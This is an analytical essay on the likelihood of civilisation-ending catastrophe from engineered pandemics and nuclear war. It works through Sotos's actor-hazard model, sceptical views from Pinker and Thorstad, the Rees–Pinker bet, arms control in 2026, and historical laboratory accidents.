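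A later paper, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021), ranks the danger from AI below the danger from people with biotechnology. It calculates the median for three values of *E*, with *P* at one in a million. The other columns follow from the same formula.

| Actors (*E*) | Chance of collapse within a year | Median lifetime | Chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.3% | 231 years | 74% |
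| 30,000 | 3% | 23 years | 5% |
| 180,000 | 16% | 3.8 years | 1 in 66 million |

If 180,000 people each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing the collapse of civilisation, the hazard rate is about one in six per year, even though the risk from any one person is negligible.

Civilisation could end well before the median survival time. With 3,000 actors, there is a 5 per cent chance that it ends within 17 years and a 5 per cent chance that it lasts at least a thousand.

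### Counting the actors

Sotos got the figure of 180,000 by searching PubMed, a public index of biomedical literature, for people who had written at least five articles between 2008 and 2015 with "genetic techniques" as a major keyword. He uses this count as a stand-in for the number of people with sophisticated knowledge of genetics, which he admits has no clear definition. He assumes that anyone with such knowledge could create or at least copy a pathogen able to end civilisation.

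The result depends mostly on that assumption. *E* should include only people who know how to end civilisation, and Sotos acknowledges that not every molecular biologist belongs in it. Someone can publish five papers on genetic techniques by studying maize or by running the statistics for a group that studies inherited deafness. The count also misses people who have the skills but don't publish, such as staff in military laboratories, though there are probably too few of them to offset the overcount.

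Sotos also considers whether money is the real obstacle. If an attack cost $1 billion in staff and equipment, 2,755 people and families could have afforded it when he wrote, and the median lifetime would be 251 years. At $10 billion, 228 could have afforded it, and at $50 billion, about two dozen. He doesn't calculate medians for the two higher costs, but the formula gives about 3,000 and 29,000 years. So with *P* fixed at one in a million, the median lifetime ranges from 3.8 to about 29,000 years, depending on what one thinks an attacker would need.

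### When the number grows

*E* has probably been rising, since more and more people are trained in biology and their tools keep improving. If *E* starts at 3,000 and doubles every ten years, the median lifetime is 41 years, compared with 231 years if *E* stays at 3,000.

Growth also makes the starting number matter much less. If *E* starts at 300 instead, the median with no growth would be 2,310 years, ten times as long as before. With a doubling every decade it is 73 years, only 32 more than for the larger group, because a tenfold increase takes just over three doublings. So if Sotos has overcounted by a factor of ten or even a hundred, the median comes only a few decades later, provided that the growth continues. It can't continue forever, but with either of these starting numbers *E* has only reached around 50,000 by the median.

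*P* could fall in the meantime, but the hazard rate falls only if *P* shrinks faster than *E* grows.

### Cooper's longer estimate

The mathematician Joshua Cooper modeled this before Sotos did. In *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013), he argued that any species that reaches its space-faring age will almost immediately use its computers to work out its own genetic chemistry, and will destroy itself when some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* gives the mean lifetime of a civilization in Cooper's model as 8,000 years.

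A little of the gap arises because Cooper's 8,000 years is a mean and Sotos's 3.8 years is a median. Under a steady hazard, a few civilisations last a very long time and pull the mean up, so a mean of 8,000 years corresponds to a median of about 5,500. The rest of the gap has to come from the inputs. Cooper's figure implies a hazard of one in 8,000 a year, about 1,400 times lower than the hazard from 180,000 actors at one in a million each. Sotos's formula would give Cooper's figure if *P* stayed at one in a million but only 125 people had the capability, or if 180,000 people had it but *P* were about one in 1.4 billion.

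Cooper also has a worse catastrophe in mind, a pathogen that kills everyone, while Sotos includes a collapse that most people might survive. We would therefore expect a longer wait for Cooper's event even if the two men agreed about the biology.

### Testing the assumptions

The formula assumes that the actors behave independently, but people influence each other. A war or an apocalyptic movement might make many of them dangerous in the same year. Suppose that the 180,000 are harmless in nine years out of ten and ten times as dangerous in the tenth. The average danger is unchanged, but the median lifetime rises from 3.8 years to about 8, because more of the attacks would fall in the same year, and any after the first would make no difference. If failed attempts inspired others to try, that would shorten the median lifetime. And if an attack takes a team of five, *E* should be the number of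 teams that could form, and *P* should allow for the chance that a member loses his nerve or calls the police.

A constant *P* also means that everyone has the same chance of attacking every year, regardless of what they did in earlier years. Wanting to end civilisation may be more like a lasting trait that very few people have. If one person in a million has the trait, roughly the share that Bostrom thinks may be beyond deterrence, and everyone with it attacks as soon as they are able, a group of 180,000 has about an 84 per cent chance of containing no attackers. Such a group stays harmless until new people join. With 6,000 newcomers a year, the median lifetime is about 85 years, compared with 3.8 years when one in a million was the annual chance. The truth is probably somewhere between the two, since people change. Sotos mentions the mathematician John Nash, who did the work that won him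 a Nobel Prize before he developed severe schizophrenia.

The model also assumes that the weapon never fails. To relax this assumption, we can treat *P* as the chance that somebody tries multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. The chance of success may be tiny, because it is hard to make a biological weapon that works. Vaccines, masks and early detection would lower it further. If they stopped nine attacks in ten, the median time to catastrophe would be ten times as long with a constant *E*, but only about 33 years longer if *E* doubled every decade.

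### The record since 2016

Sotos's count of authors ends in 2015, so the years since provide a rough test. If 180,000 people each had a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation every year from the start of 2016, civilisation had about a one-in-seven chance of surviving until October 2026.

Luck of that kind is not extraordinary, so the record doesn't refute the combination outright, but it does favour lower numbers. With 3,000 actors, the chance of civilisation surviving this long was 97 per cent, so someone who in 2016 thought 3,000 and 180,000 equally likely should now put only about 13 per cent on 180,000. Sotos also remarks that one in a million is probably too low for people who know how to end civilisation. At one in 100,000, the chance that 180,000 of them would have left civilisation standing is about one in 250 million. So either far fewer people have the capability than he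 counted, or *P* is far lower than he thinks.

Some people distrust this test because only a civilisation that is still standing can carry it out. The objection is weaker here than it would be for extinction, since a collapse in Sotos's sense could leave many people alive to notice it. Failed attempts would also leave witnesses. Suppose *P* is one in a million because one capable person in 10,000 tries each year and one attempt in a hundred succeeds. Then 180,000 capable people would have made about 18 attempts a year, or nearly 200 since 2016, and the public record contains nothing like that many.

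### Differences between actors and doubt about *P*

The formula gives everyone the same *P*, although most biologists are surely harmless and a few may not be. This matters very little, because in Sotos's treatment an actor three times as dangerous as the rest counts as three actors. That works well as long as nobody's *P* is above about 0.1.

Beyond that point, variation between actors shortens survival slightly. If two actors each have a 50 per cent chance of ending civilisation, civilisation has a 25 per cent chance of surviving. If one is certain to end it and the other never would, the average is the same but civilisation has no chance. In Sotos's example, one of the 2,755 billionaires has a 15 per cent chance each year of ending civilisation, and each of the others has a one-in-a-million chance. Civilisation's median lifetime is then 4.2 years, compared with 4.5 years if the same total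 danger were spread evenly, so even in this extreme case the difference is only a few months.

The other kind of variation is our own uncertainty about the value of *P* that all the actors share. Sotos does not consider it, but it has a large effect in the opposite direction. Suppose there are 30,000 actors. If *P* is known to be one in a million, the chance of surviving a century is 5 per cent. If *P* is instead equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 in a million, it still averages one in a million, but the chance of survival rises to 37 per cent, which is the average of 74 per cent for the lower value and 0.3 per cent for the higher.

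Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, found the general form of this result while studying why people prefer a reward now to a larger one later. A promised reward may vanish before it arrives. If the risk of this is constant but unknown, each day the reward survives is evidence that the risk is low, so the effective hazard falls over time even though the real one never changes. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* sets out Sozou's formula. When the possible rates follow an exponential distribution with mean *k*, the chance of surviving for a time *t* is 1/(1 + *kt*). With a mean hazard of 3 per cent a year, the chance of surviving is 25 per cent over a century and about 3 per cent over a thousand years, whereas a hazard known to be 3 per cent a year leaves practically no chance of surviving a thousand years.

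Over a single year, the risk is almost the same whether the hazard is known or uncertain, so none of this makes next year safer. In the example with two possible values of *P*, there is still an even chance that we live in the world where the median lifetime is 12 years. But because *P* is uncertain, putting a best guess for it into the formula doesn't give the chance that civilisation lasts a century. Even if the guess is right on average, the result can be far too low.

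### Why nobody else is visible

Sotos also uses his model to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that a galaxy with so many stars shows no sign of other civilisations. The astronomer Frank Drake's equation estimates how many civilisations are sending out signals. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by a series of fractions, such as the share of planets on which life arises, and by *L*, the average number of years a civilisation keeps signalling. According to *The Drake Equation at 60* (2021), we can find out *L* only by waiting for aliens to make contact and asking them. Several early supporters of the search for aliens thought as many as 99 per cent of civilisations destroy themselves before making contact. For that reason, the astronomer Iosif Shklovskii, who had written a textbook on the subject with Sagan, eventually gave up the search.

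Losing 99 per cent may not be enough, because if millions of civilisations had arisen, tens of thousands would remain. Sotos's formula eliminates far more. Half of all civilisations are gone after one median lifetime, three quarters after two, and all but one in 10^24 after 80. With a median of 231 years, this takes about 18,500 years, a very short time in the history of a galaxy. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* compares the result to the "Great Filter", Robin Hanson's name for whatever stops nearly all life from spreading across the stars. The result depends on every civilisation developing advanced biotechnology before it starts to colonise space in earnest.

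It also depends on every civilisation having the same constant hazard, which seems very unlikely for species that evolved separately. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) relies on the known result that if the members of a population have different constant death rates, the death rate of the whole population falls over time. This happens because the most fragile members tend to die first. If hazards varied between civilisations as Sozou's formula assumes, one in 81 would still exist after 80 median lifetimes.

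*Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) considers the possibility that the longer an alien signal has lasted, the longer it can be expected to continue. If the expected remaining time equals the time already passed, about one in 13,000 signals lasts at least 80 times the median lifetime, far more than one in 10^24.

A few exceptions would weaken the explanation just as much. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial* (2018) notes that a civilisation must "stabilize" itself to last. If just one civilisation in a million managed this, it would survive indefinitely, however quickly the others perished.

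The silence has other explanations. *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (2015) sorts the proposed answers into three broad classes, only one of which involves civilisations perishing, and judges all three still viable. There may not even be a paradox. *SSC Journal Club* (2018) describes an argument by Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord that an empty galaxy is unsurprising once we account for how uncertain the terms in Drake's equation are. As with *P*, averaging the result over uncertain values can give a very different answer from calculating it with the average value. The silence is therefore weak evidence about *E* and *P*.

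The model shows that civilisation's expected lifetime depends on the product of *E* and *P*. Halving *E*, the number of people with the capability, helps exactly as much as halving *P*, the chance that each of them uses it. Even if *P* is very small, the expected lifetime can be short if *E* is large. Both values have to come from outside the model. Whether *E* is closer to two dozen or to 180,000 depends on what it takes to make and spread such a pathogen, and *P* depends on how many of the people who could do it would want to.

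## The view that such a catastrophe is unlikely or avoidable

In *Enlightenment now*, the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker (2018) argues that very few people want to commit mass murder, only some of them could make an effective biological or cyber weapon, and only some of their plans would work. He argues that most of the successful plans would cause a disaster "after which life goes on", and few if any would end civilisation.

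Bostrom guesses that about 8,000 people are beyond deterrence. If, to use invented figures, one in 100 of them has the necessary skill, one skilled plan in 100 works, and one working plan in 1,000 ends civilisation, the expected number of catastrophes from all 8,000 people is 0.0008. But the fraction with the skill depends on technology. If new tools gave the skill to one in two of them, the expected number would be fifty times as high.

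Pinker doubts that tools would help that much, because a complicated plot also takes intelligence and discipline. People who bring in helpers risk one of them blundering or talking to the police.

The other half of Pinker's case concerns institutions. In an essay adapted from the book, he points out that governments ended most atmospheric nuclear testing, dealt with the ozone hole and cut nuclear arsenals by 85 per cent. The world also survived Stalin and Mao, whom he calls half-mad despots with nuclear weapons. He considers nuclear war a real and unsolved problem, but thinks people can solve it with stronger international institutions, nuclear forces that are slower to launch, and verified arms reductions.

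He also thinks alarm is harmful. Fear of a "missile gap" that did not exist set off the arms race of the 1960s, and fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons helped justify the invasion of 2003. People who believe the world is doomed may stop trying to save it. His favourite example of a false alarm is the fear that the Y2K bug would make computers fail when the year 2000 began. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs, but many countries and small businesses that had done nothing had no problems either.

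Y2K is a good example because those who prepared for it can be compared with those who didn't. When everyone acts on a warning, nobody can tell afterwards whether it was false, because acting on it may have prevented the harm. The ozone layer, for example, is in better shape partly because scientists raised the alarm.

Schneier, in *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?*, objects that Pinker's trends are averages, whereas technology increases the damage a single attacker can do. A population can become less violent on average while its most violent member becomes more dangerous. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* accuses Pinker of attacking straw men and taking at least two quotations out of context, but the argument about shrinking fractions doesn't depend on those quotations.

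### The wager with Martin Rees

Rees, the astronomer who gave civilisation even odds of surviving the century, made a smaller claim on Long Bets, a website for public wagers. He predicted that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in one event, within a six-month period beginning before the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack. Pinker bet against him in 2017 for $400, which would go to charity.

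Covid-19 easily met the wager's condition about size. The science writer Matt Ridley gives at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December. But the wager excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on the cause. Rees reports in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), which he wrote with Pinker, that most experts in January 2021 thought the virus had jumped from animals to people, in which case Pinker would have won. Neither man thought they could dismiss a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, however, so they put off settling.

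In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed that Rees would win their bet if, by the end of 2024, at least two public health agencies from a list of 11 had stated that the pandemic more likely than not began with a laboratory leak. Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, a letter to the *Spectator*, explains that they took this rule from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus because their own wording had been too vague. That question, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), resolved as "No", so Pinker won under the agreed rule.

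The rule settled the bet without establishing where the virus came from. Ridley, who believes it came from the laboratory, thought the agencies would stay silent whatever the truth was. When he asked Rees and Pinker for their own views in late 2024, Rees thought the odds had tilted towards a laboratory origin, and Pinker, who was about to win the bet, put the chance of a laboratory origin at 0.6.

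Weeks after the deadline, the CIA favoured a laboratory origin of the coronavirus, with low confidence. Fortune (2025) reported that the agency had reanalysed old intelligence and still considered both explanations plausible. Its assessment would not have counted even before the deadline, because the CIA isn't a health agency. ETV Bharat's *WHO Calls On All Nations To Share Evidence* (2026) reports that the World Health Organization's expert group considers certainty impossible without more information, some of which China has not supplied. The White House now openly supports the leak explanation, but according to Al Jazeera's *البيت الأبيض يكشف خيوطا جديدة عن انتشار فيروس كورونا* (2026), its web page repeats the findings of a 2024 congressional report and presents no new scientific study.

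Even proof of where the virus came from would reveal little about how often laboratory accidents cause pandemics, because it would settle only one case. If an accident did cause this pandemic, and was the only one to do so in the 18 years from 2003 to 2020, the record would fit an annual chance of anywhere from about 0.14 to 27 per cent by the usual statistical standard. If the virus came from an animal, there were no such accidents, and the record would fit a chance of anywhere from zero to nearly 20 per cent, which is almost entirely within the first range.

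The wager exposes a gap in Pinker's argument, regardless of who should have won. His fractions begin with people who want to cause mayhem, so they leave out accidents. The rarity of malice offers no protection against a well-meaning researcher who accidentally lets a virus escape. That risk depends on how many laboratories handle dangerous pathogens and how careful they are.

### Thorstad on the burden of proof

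A pandemic would have to kill dozens of times as many people as Covid-19 did to reach Bostrom's threshold for devastation. In *Exaggerating the risks*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) asks why anyone should expect a biological catastrophe so much worse. He mainly disputes Ord's estimate that engineered pandemics have a one-in-30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. He notes that other leading figures in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, give estimates of between 1 and 3.3 per cent for biological risks.

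He begins by saying that people who write about the long-term future like to stress how many future humans there might be, but rarely stress that a probability can be one in ten billion, or far lower. Most events, he argues, have no more than that sort of chance of ending humanity. An estimate of one in 30 is therefore an extraordinary claim, so the person making it has to provide the evidence, and critics don't have to prove it wrong.

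Thorstad then goes through Ord's reasons, and finds that most of them support a weaker conclusion:

- Scientists have made a flu virus more transmissible between mammals, and pathogens have escaped from laboratories. Both facts were well known to the experts who wrote a thousand-page report on such research for the US government, and the worst case they modelled was 80 million deaths. That is about 1 per cent of humanity.
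- The Soviet Union employed 9,000 scientists to make weapons out of diseases. Thorstad quotes a specialist who concluded that, after 20 years, they still had nothing that would have changed the outcome of a battle.
- Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with several thousand members, killed 22 people with nerve agents and tried to weaponise anthrax. Ord says that the cult wanted to destroy humanity, which Thorstad denies. He adds that the motive would not show that anyone will have the means.
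- Biotechnology is getting easier to use. Ord asks what happens when the people able to start a pandemic include a group like Aum. Thorstad replies that a question isn't an argument.

He also cites synthetic biology specialists Catherine Jefferson and her colleagues, who expect any bioterrorist to use an imperfect strain and spread it crudely, causing far fewer casualties than the usual scenarios assume.

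Thorstad is right that a list of worrying facts doesn't justify an estimate of one in 30. Ord could have divided the risk into steps and estimated each one, which would have let readers see where they disagreed. But a critic who offers a number has to justify it too. If Ord has given no good reason for one in 30, the reader is left without a good estimate, and that isn't a good reason to believe one in ten billion. Much also depends on what the risk is compared with. Events that threaten humanity are vanishingly rare among all events, but nobody knows how rare they are among technologies that might let a few people release something that copies itself, because there have been so few such technologies.

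A commenter on Thorstad's post argues that amateur biology may be far more dangerous in 2085 than in 2023, and that nobody can have direct evidence about it yet. The specialists Thorstad cites know what is difficult now, but Ord's estimate covers the period to the end of the century.

Forecasting records don't show whom to trust either. A 2022 tournament had 169 participants, including specialists and "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate on earlier questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the two groups' answers on 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025, and finds them about equally accurate. Even a better record over three years might not mean better forecasts of events that have never happened.

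### Chances of less than one in a trillion

Some sceptics give numerical estimates. One critic of Ord puts the annual chance of extinction at 5.93 × 10^−12 from nuclear war, 6.36 × 10^−14 from war in general and 4.35 × 10^−15 from terrorist attacks. The figure for war in general is lower than the figure for nuclear war because the critic used a different method to estimate it. Ord's estimate for nuclear war, one in 1,000 per century, is about one in 100,000 a year. That is more than a million times the critic's estimate, though Ord's figure also covers permanent collapse.

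The critic describes the figures for war and terrorism as priors, or starting points to adjust as more evidence comes in. The usual way to get such a prior is to fit a curve to the death tolls of past events and extend it until the toll equals the whole population. Big attacks are much rarer than small ones, and the curve describes how quickly their frequency falls as the death toll rises.

A simplified version shows how the numbers get so small. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. Suppose an attack at least that deadly happens once in 50 years, and that the chance of exceeding a death toll falls as a power of the toll:

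annual chance of at least *x* deaths = 0.02 × (3,000 / *x*)^*a*.

An attack that killed all eight billion people would kill about 2.7 million times as many as the attacks of 11 September. If *a* is 2, the annual chance of such an attack is about 3 × 10^−15, close to the critic's figure. If *a* is 1, it is about 7 × 10^−9, 2.7 million times higher. Both values of *a* give the same chance of an attack that kills 3,000 people, and no terrorist attack has killed many more than that, so there are no data for attacks anywhere near large enough to kill everyone. Pinker himself warns that past events are of little help in estimating such extremes, because the few data points there tend to stray from any smooth curve. This is as much a reason to doubt very low estimates as high ones.

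A worse problem is that almost all the attacks on record involved bombs, guns, fire or vehicles, each of which does its damage once. A curve fitted to these attacks describes how rarely people manage to kill many others by such means. It may be accurate for bombs and still be a poor guide to attacks that use a contagious pathogen.

Someone who accepts the curve should therefore allow for the chance that it is wrong. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that terrorism will work differently in future, and that the annual risk of extinction in that case would be one in a million. The overall annual risk is then at least one in a billion, about 200,000 times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the method is wrong. An estimate of 10^−15 makes sense only for someone almost certain of the method.

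The same critic goes further and argues that even human extinction might not be an existential catastrophe, since another intelligent species could evolve. The last mass extinction, which killed the dinosaurs, happened 66 million years ago. The critic doubles this to get an average wait of 132 million years for a new intelligent species, and assumes that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion. The chance that none appears in that time is

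e^(−1,000/132) ≈ 0.05%.

This would hardly comfort anyone who cares about the people who died. It also relies on a single interval from a planet where intelligence did evolve, and there are no observers on planets where it never did.

### Whether restraint has grown

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Fear of retaliation explains much of this, but not all. The United States in Korea and Vietnam, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, fought enemies that had no nuclear weapons, and accepted stalemate or defeat rather than use their own. Those enemies had powerful allies, so fear of retaliation may still have played a part. Even so, these cases suggest that leaders came to see nuclear weapons as something a decent or prudent state doesn't use.

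Eighty-one years without nuclear use is long enough to rule out a very high annual risk, but not a worrying one. If the risk had been 4 per cent a year throughout, the chance of no nuclear use in that time would have been less than 4 per cent. At 1 per cent a year it would have been 44 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent a year it would have been 92 per cent. Someone who began by thinking 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent equally likely should now favour the lower figure by about two to one.

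Stockpiles have also fallen, from a peak of about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to some 10,500, a cut of 85 per cent. This limits how bad a war could be but has less effect on how likely one is, because a crisis between two states with 1,500 warheads each can go wrong in the same ways as one between states with 15,000 each.

Most countries have also renounced chemical and biological weapons by treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an inspectorate, and its members have destroyed the stockpiles they declared. Syria's government nonetheless used sarin and chlorine during its civil war. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is much weaker. Ord and Thorstad agree that it has a tiny staff and no effective way to monitor members or make them comply.

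The Soviet Union helped create the Biological Weapons Convention and then violated it by running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Ord describes more than a dozen secret laboratories, reported stockpiles of over 20 tons of smallpox and of plague, and lethal accidents. Other governments learned the size of the programme mainly from defectors.

Sceptics and alarmed writers both cite this case. Ord takes it as evidence that a treaty without inspections can't restrain a great power, while Thorstad takes it as evidence that even a great power, with thousands of scientists and two decades of work, couldn't make the weapons very useful. Both can be right. But if states have mostly left biological weapons alone because the weapons were unreliable, that restraint may weaken as the weapons improve. Restraint based on moral revulsion would be more durable, but we can't tell from the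 treaty record alone which reason mattered more.

### Nuclear arms control in 2026

In 2018 Pinker expected further reductions in the world's nuclear stockpiles. New START, the last treaty that limited the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), each side could deploy at most 1,550 strategic warheads on at most 700 missiles and heavy bombers, and could inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19, and the war in Ukraine kept them from resuming normally.

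Russia offered to keep to the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, but says it never got a reply. The Trump administration wants a treaty that includes China, and China objects that its arsenal is much smaller. DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* that negotiations on a replacement treaty had still not begun at the end of September.

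Other changes point the same way. Soha's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026) reports that France, which has nearly 300 warheads, plans to strengthen its deterrent and will stop publishing the size of its arsenal. In 2024, Russia widened the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons. They now include an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear power's support, a description that Moscow could apply to Ukraine. NBC has reported that the Pentagon is studying a strategy that relies more on short-range nuclear weapons.

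*Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026) reports that Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. This is another hopeful sign, but Blinova writes for Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, and a statement of principle is much weaker than a limit that inspectors can check.

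Ord had predicted much of this two years before New START expired. He thought stockpiles would probably grow again, and he was worried by the MacArthur Foundation's withdrawal from the field, since it had provided about 45 per cent of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction. The treaty's expiry does not in itself add warheads, and the norm against using nuclear weapons has held. But Pinker's evidence for better institutions included shrinking arsenals, a trend he expected to continue, and the institutions behind that trend have weakened since he wrote.

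### Near misses and luck

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain thought that war might have begun and wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing, but Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer on board, talked him out of it. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve far more missiles and reported a false alarm.

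Some see these episodes as proof that the world survived by luck. Others think they show that the safeguards worked, because both times a trained person stopped to think. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 helps somewhat in judging between these views. If there were ten crises as serious as these and each had an even chance of ending in nuclear war, the world had about one chance in 1,000 of getting through them all. If each had one chance in 50, it had an 82 per cent chance. So the typical near miss was probably less likely to end in nuclear war than the most dramatic accounts suggest. Even at one in 50, though, the ten crises together would have carried an 18 per cent risk of nuclear war, which is a large risk with so many lives at stake.

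This reasoning assumes that survival is evidence of safety, which some people dispute when the danger is extinction. Anyone alive to examine the record will find that humanity has survived so far, whether the danger was large or small, so finding this seems to prove nothing.

If 100 inhabited planets each had a 3 per cent chance of extinction every year, and another 100 had a 0.1 per cent chance, about eight of the dangerous planets and 92 of the safer ones would still have inhabitants after 81 years. Survivors on both kinds of planet would have the same record of no extinctions. But a survivor who knew only these odds and her planet's record should think it very likely that she lived on one of the safer planets, because most of the surviving planets would be safer ones.

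The opposing view is that she should take her own existence for granted. She could not have found herself on a dead planet, so being alive gives her no reason to move from even odds. The philosopher John Leslie's story of the firing squad is a good reply. If dozens of marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss, he would be foolish to dismiss it because he couldn't have wondered about it otherwise. He should suspect that they meant to miss. Defenders of the opposing view can answer that the prisoner existed before the shots, whereas most people alive today were born after 1962 and would never have existed if the Cuban missile crisis had ended humanity. Philosophers still disagree about how much this difference matters.

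Much of the evidence avoids survivorship bias, because any disaster short of extinction leaves witnesses. Suppose that for every nuclear war that killed everyone, ten would kill only millions. If the chance of extinction were 1 per cent a year, the chance of one of these smaller wars would be about 10 per cent a year, and the world would have had one chance in 5,000 of avoiding them for the 81 years since 1945. The absence of nuclear war in that time is therefore evidence against a high risk of extinction, unless extinction could come without smaller disasters first.

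Other species provide further evidence, because people can observe their extinctions. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and Thorstad knows of only one confirmed case of disease wiping out a mammal species, a rat on Christmas Island. That is good evidence that natural plagues rarely cause extinction, but it isn't evidence about engineered ones. People have few years of experience with engineered plagues, and the kind of weapon that worries Ord most may not exist yet.

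### Millions of deaths and extinction

At least four events in the last 120 years each killed more than ten million people: the two world wars, the influenza of 1918 and Covid-19. None came close to killing 15 per cent of humanity. The Black Death and other great plagues killed between a quarter and a half of the people in some regions, and Ord himself points out that civilisation there faltered but recovered.

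Extinction is even harder to cause. A plague that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave about 800,000 alive. By the higher estimates Ord cites, some 7,000 might be enough for the species to recover, though not if they were scattered and starving. Ord also accepts that there is no known way for an all-out war with today's nuclear arsenals to kill everyone, which is one reason his estimate of the risk from nuclear war is so much lower than his estimate for engineered pandemics. His warnings about natural pandemics are mostly about a permanent collapse of civilisation that some people survive.

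Sceptics and alarmed writers can therefore agree that a disaster that kills millions is far more likely than extinction and still disagree about which deserves more effort. If the annual chance is 1 per cent for a disaster that kills ten million people and one in 100,000 for extinction, the average toll is 100,000 deaths a year from the first and 80,000 from the second, not counting future generations. If the annual chance of extinction is one in a trillion, its average toll is less than one death a century.

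Some precautions are worth taking whichever figure is right. Rees and Pinker bet against each other, but they later agreed that the world had been badly prepared for Covid-19, wherever it came from. They also saw a case for tighter security and independent monitoring at laboratories that study lethal pathogens.

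## How close biological weapons are to causing such a catastrophe without AI

A laboratory accident can cause harm worldwide because living agents copy themselves. If each infected person infects two others, a single case leads to more than a billion new ones in the thirtieth round of infection. The outbreak spreads without further action by whoever started it, though in practice the growth slows as people become immune or stay at home.

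Biological weapons also don't depend on anything like enriched uranium that inspectors could monitor. Microbes live in soil, animals and hospital patients, and making vaccines takes much the same equipment as making biological weapons.

Knowledge that helps prevent pandemics is just as hard to separate from knowledge that helps cause them. In 2011 two teams, led by the virologists Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, showed that bird flu could become contagious between mammals. This was useful to people who monitor wild strains for pandemic risk, and potentially to anyone who wanted to start a pandemic. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* recounts how a US government advisory board recommended against publishing the papers and a moratorium on such research followed. The board later changed its mind, and both papers came out in 2012.

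The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* revived the same argument in July 2026. It ends federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous, and requires an independent body to review work that might do so. It does not ban privately funded research; a ban would take new legislation. Specialists warn in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that restricting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for an outbreak.

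### Accidents and attacks so far

The best-documented victims of the Soviet Union's huge biological weapons programme were Soviet citizens. In the spring of 1979, workers at a military plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, and nobody replaced it. The machines ran for several hours without it, and anthrax drifted over a ceramics factory and a nearby town. The authorities blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, Soviet reports listed 96 cases and 66 deaths, witnesses reported about 105 deaths, and one article claimed as many as a thousand. The true number is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

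Anthrax hardly ever spreads between people, so the Sverdlovsk outbreak did not extend beyond those who had breathed in the spores. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes Sverdlovsk as the only well-documented accident in a state weapons programme since 1975, but states that there were almost certainly several others.

Ordinary laboratories have had accidents with contagious agents too. The last person to die of smallpox, in 1978, was Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a laboratory in Birmingham, England, that kept the virus. Health officials isolated and vaccinated the people she had met, and only her mother caught the disease from her.

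The influenza of 1977 spread much further. An H1N1 strain, of a type that had disappeared from circulation twenty years earlier, turned up in northern China in May and in the Soviet Union by November, then spread around the world. Flu viruses normally change a great deal in two decades, but this one was almost identical to samples from 1950. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* infers that it had been in storage and most likely escaped through a laboratory accident or a trial of a live vaccine. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* reports that experts at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in April 1976 had urged extreme caution about plans to develop live vaccines from another H1N1 strain. The timing suggests a link, but *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* notes that nobody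 has confirmed a laboratory origin.

The 1977 disease was mild and mainly affected people under 25, because older people had been exposed to similar viruses before 1957. Even so, a commonly repeated estimate is that it killed 700,000 people. If it came from a freezer, human error has already started one pandemic, and the death toll was limited mostly because half the world happened to be immune.

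A similar mistake in 2005 caused no outbreak. Laboratories in 18 countries received test kits that accidentally contained a flu virus that had stopped circulating in 1968. Nobody born since then had been exposed to it. WHO and the US Centers for Disease Control told the laboratories to destroy the samples.

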